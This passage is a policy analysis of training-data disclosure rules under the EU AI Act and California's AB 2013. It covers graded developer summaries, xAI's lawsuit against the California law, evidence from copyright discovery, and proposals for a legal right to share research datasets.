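The disclosures require little detail. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under a billion tokens, between a billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3, with 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text, and OPEN-1B, with 400 billion, would fall in the same range. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Just in time* notes that licensed data need less description than other kinds. The most demanding item is a list of the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content, and MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement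 for AI models sparks confusion* reported that its scope was unclear.

The low detail is partly deliberate. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and it is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. It is of little use to a safety researcher. The form covers the removal of illegal content, such as images of child abuse, but a laboratory manual that could help someone make a weapon may be legal to own. A developer can therefore complete every field without mentioning whether it filtered out dangerous knowledge. It can also leave out whether its data contained test questions.

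The summary is due when the model goes on the market. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 and may omit information that is unavailable or too burdensome to provide if they explain why.

### Four summaries and a stray file

In the first year of the disclosure duty, the Commission could not yet punish companies for ignoring it, and the big companies mostly ignored it. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that both companies' model cards described the data only very briefly.

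In January 2026, three researchers from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and Mozilla tried to find every summary. They looked first at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They eventually found four, all for small or open models, and graded them along with a file in the repository of Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the form but did not claim to be a summary.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded each document by breaking the form down into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted towards a transparency score, and those on accessibility and ease of understanding counted towards a usefulness score. One person graded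 each document and a second verified the result.

| Document | Transparency | Usefulness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% | Some irrelevant information |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash, Poland) | 88.0% | 71.1% | Sends readers to other papers for its public datasets |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% | No contact details for the company itself |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% | Puts models used for synthetic data in the wrong field |
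| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% | Whole parts missing |

In the Phi-4 file, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much an outsider learns. Bria scored 100% for transparency on all six parts about data sources and processing, largely because it trains only on licensed data, which the form lets it describe briefly. Nobody outside the company can look at those data. Apertus, a model whose data anyone can search, got a similar score.

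The overall figures are also unreliable. Blankvoort and colleagues say they averaged the scores for the parts of the form, but averaging their published scores gives SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness and Bielik about 83%, which reverses their published order. The gap between Phi-4 and the other four models is far too large for this to matter, but the ranking of those four means little.

### Enforcement from August 2026

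On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The prospect of fines prompted developers to publish summaries, and by 7 August the Dublin researchers had found 39, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral.

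AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the public summaries a typical grade of C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they had used, so nobody could look up which pages had been used for training. No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. Some developers, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, information that website owners need to block them.

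Some answers were too vague to commit the developer to anything. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it filtered the data for that model. In its summary for Grok, xAI did not mention removing child abuse images, even in the section on illegal content. The omission matters because LAION's filters missed such images, and outsiders found them only because they could inspect the dataset.

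The lab has kept counting. Its running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries by the autumn, of which it had graded 64. Six got an A or A+ for transparency, nine a B or B+, 46 a C or C+, and three a D or D+. All six in the top group came from European projects, including Apertus and Pleias. A selection shows how little the grade depends on whether the weights are public:

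| Model | Weights | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Open | B+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Open | B | C+ |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | C+ | C |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Closed | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | C | C |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | Closed | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Open | D+ | D+ |

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could find none. They include OpenAI's gpt-oss and four releases in IBM's Granite 4 series. IBM's inclusion is surprising because it holds the record score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM may have published summaries that the lab missed, since several companies put theirs in obscure places. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

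In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance now have summaries too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen models, which are among the most important open-weight models, are not on any of the lab's lists.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked more than 30 companies, some of which had not published the form, how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that fails to answer can get a second request and then a fine. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.

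The Commission could learn more about safety from the answers to those questions than from the public summaries, but the law does not require anyone to publish the answers. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers. An employee who knows what went into a model may be the person most likely to expose a false summary, because it looks the same as a true one to an outsider.

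### California's twelve items

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, applies to generative AI systems that people in the state can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, and fine-tuning data count. The statute lists twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
- the number of data points, which can be a general range;
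- the types of data points;
- whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose;
- when the data were collected, and whether collection continues;
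- when the developer first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data.

OpenAI's filing shows how little a developer can write in response to a disclosure law. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. This covers the statutory items on licensing and synthetic data, but it names kinds of sources rather than the sources themselves. Orr also found no explicit statement about whether the data include copyright holders' works or private information, both of which are on the statutory list.

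Fuller answers to those two questions would not have helped much. Almost every web page is under copyright, and audits of public collections suggest that any large web corpus contains personal information, so an honest developer of a large language model would nearly always have to answer yes to both. The items that cover purpose and cleaning could be more useful. A developer that had to explain why it cleaned its data might reveal which dangers it had in mind, though the statute doesn't require it to say whether the cleaning worked.

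### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the state's training data law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company made three constitutional arguments: that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation, that forcing it to describe its data is compelled speech, and that the law is too vague to follow.

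In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March 2026. He accepted that xAI faced a credible enough threat of enforcement to sue. But to win its property claim, xAI had to show that the particular information it would have to disclose was a trade secret, and the court found its claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

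xAI risked exposing its secrets by describing them more precisely in court, though courts can let companies file evidence under seal. The ruling is not a final decision on the law. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which was not enough for an injunction. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

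### Secrets, speech and lawsuits

The trade-secret argument has some force. Choosing good data is expensive, and a competitor who learned exactly how a company mixed and filtered its sources could save a lot of work. The Olmo 3 team had to train many small models to decide how much weight to give each topic. But neither law requires a developer to publish its exact mixture or its filtering code. xAI itself has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model, and they earned about the same grades as its rivals' summaries. Developers can evidently write summaries like these without revealing much of value.

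The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief in July supporting the law on the issue of compelled speech. The institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, and that the companies building these systems should not also decide what the public gets to know about them. This is a better argument for a specific law than for a vague one. If California accepts filings as general as OpenAI's, xAI can reasonably ask what useful information the public gets in exchange for the burden.

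Copyright is probably the strongest reason for companies to disclose little about their training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Any company that had done something similar would have a reason not to publish a list of its sources.

The gaps in the EU summaries are more consistent with fear of lawsuits than with protecting trade secrets. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning which Common Crawl snapshots a company had used, because anyone can download them all, but the same fact could determine whether a website owner sues. The pattern does not prove a motive, and some developers may just have followed the vague example of the first company to file.

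Anthropic's legal risk came from acquiring and keeping pirated copies, so the settlement does not show that every disclosure is dangerous. Before the parties settled, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which does not require the authors' permission. Under that ruling, a developer with lawfully acquired data had less to fear from naming its sources. Other courts could decide differently, and a cautious lawyer would still advise saying as little as possible.

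### What came out in court

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. Developers have revealed much more about their data through this process, called discovery, than in any summary.

Alsup's ruling of June 2025 described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors, internal messages showed that employees were worried about using pirated books, and that Meta took books from pirate libraries including LibGen after the matter was raised with Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had publicly described Llama 3.1's training data only in four broad categories of text. Meta won the case, but the messages had already become public.

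The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the EU summaries it read in August mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summaries did not say which domains it had crawled. This doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, because many of the suits concern older models, for which summaries are not yet due, and a developer may have dropped a disputed source before training its newer models.

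| | Public summaries | Discovery in copyright suits |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | In principle, every new general-purpose model on the EU market | Those someone has sued over |
| Detail | Categories and a few dataset names | Individual files, dates and internal discussions |
| Can anyone test the answers? | The Commission can demand more | Opposing lawyers, with testimony under oath |
| Who learns the result | Everyone | Mostly the parties, unless a court makes it public |
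| Subject | Sources, opt-outs and illegal content | Whatever bears on the claim |

Discovery would be a poor substitute for a disclosure law because it takes years, much of the evidence stays confidential, and a settlement usually ends it. Authors who sue also have no reason to ask whether a developer trained on benchmark questions or removed instructions for making a pathogen, so the record from these cases contains a good deal of information about piracy and almost none about safety. The cases do show that developers often hold detailed records of their sources, so a developer that publishes a vague summary could usually have given more detail.

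### Reasons as well as contents

Orr argues that better lists would not be enough to hold developers accountable. A list shows what is in a dataset but not why the developer chose it, and those choices determine whose data a company uses and who bears the harm. Orr's example is web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, and outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Earlier research suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional websites. Orr also warns that documentation written afterwards tends to make improvised decisions look orderly, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

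Orr's point holds for the filings, but less so for California's statute, which requires developers to explain the purpose of their datasets and of any cleaning. C4 supports the point only in part. Knowing where its makers got their list of banned words helps explain why harmless pages about gay people were removed, but Dodge and colleagues discovered this only by examining the deleted pages.

### A legal right to share data

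Some developers would like to publish their data but are afraid to. EU copyright law has two exceptions that let people copy works for text and data mining (analysing large collections by computer). Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive covers scientific research by universities and similar bodies. Article 4 covers anyone, but lets copyright holders opt out. Neither clearly allows researchers to share the collections they make.

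Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026) draws on eight interviews with people from seven European projects, most of them building open models. The projects' biggest legal problem was uncertainty about whether and how copyright exceptions cover AI training. Research institutions often relied on the stricter Article 4, although legislators had written Article 3 for them. Because the rules on sharing differ between countries, each team also used its own web crawl, duplicating work that public money had often already paid for.

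The study proposes giving research institutions a right that no contract could remove to host and republish curated training data for peer review and evaluation. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a Commission consultation on copyright that closed on 3 November, makes a similar proposal and gives reproducibility as the reason. Copyright holders have grounds to object, since anyone could copy a published collection of their work for other purposes. Limiting access to registered researchers would reduce that risk but exclude some of the outsiders who might find a problem.

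Such a right would weaken the legal case for describing data instead of sharing it, at least for universities and public projects. A reviewer of the next Apertus could search text that its makers cannot lawfully republish today. The proposals would permit publication but not require it, so they would not oblige Moonshot, Alibaba or OpenAI to share anything.
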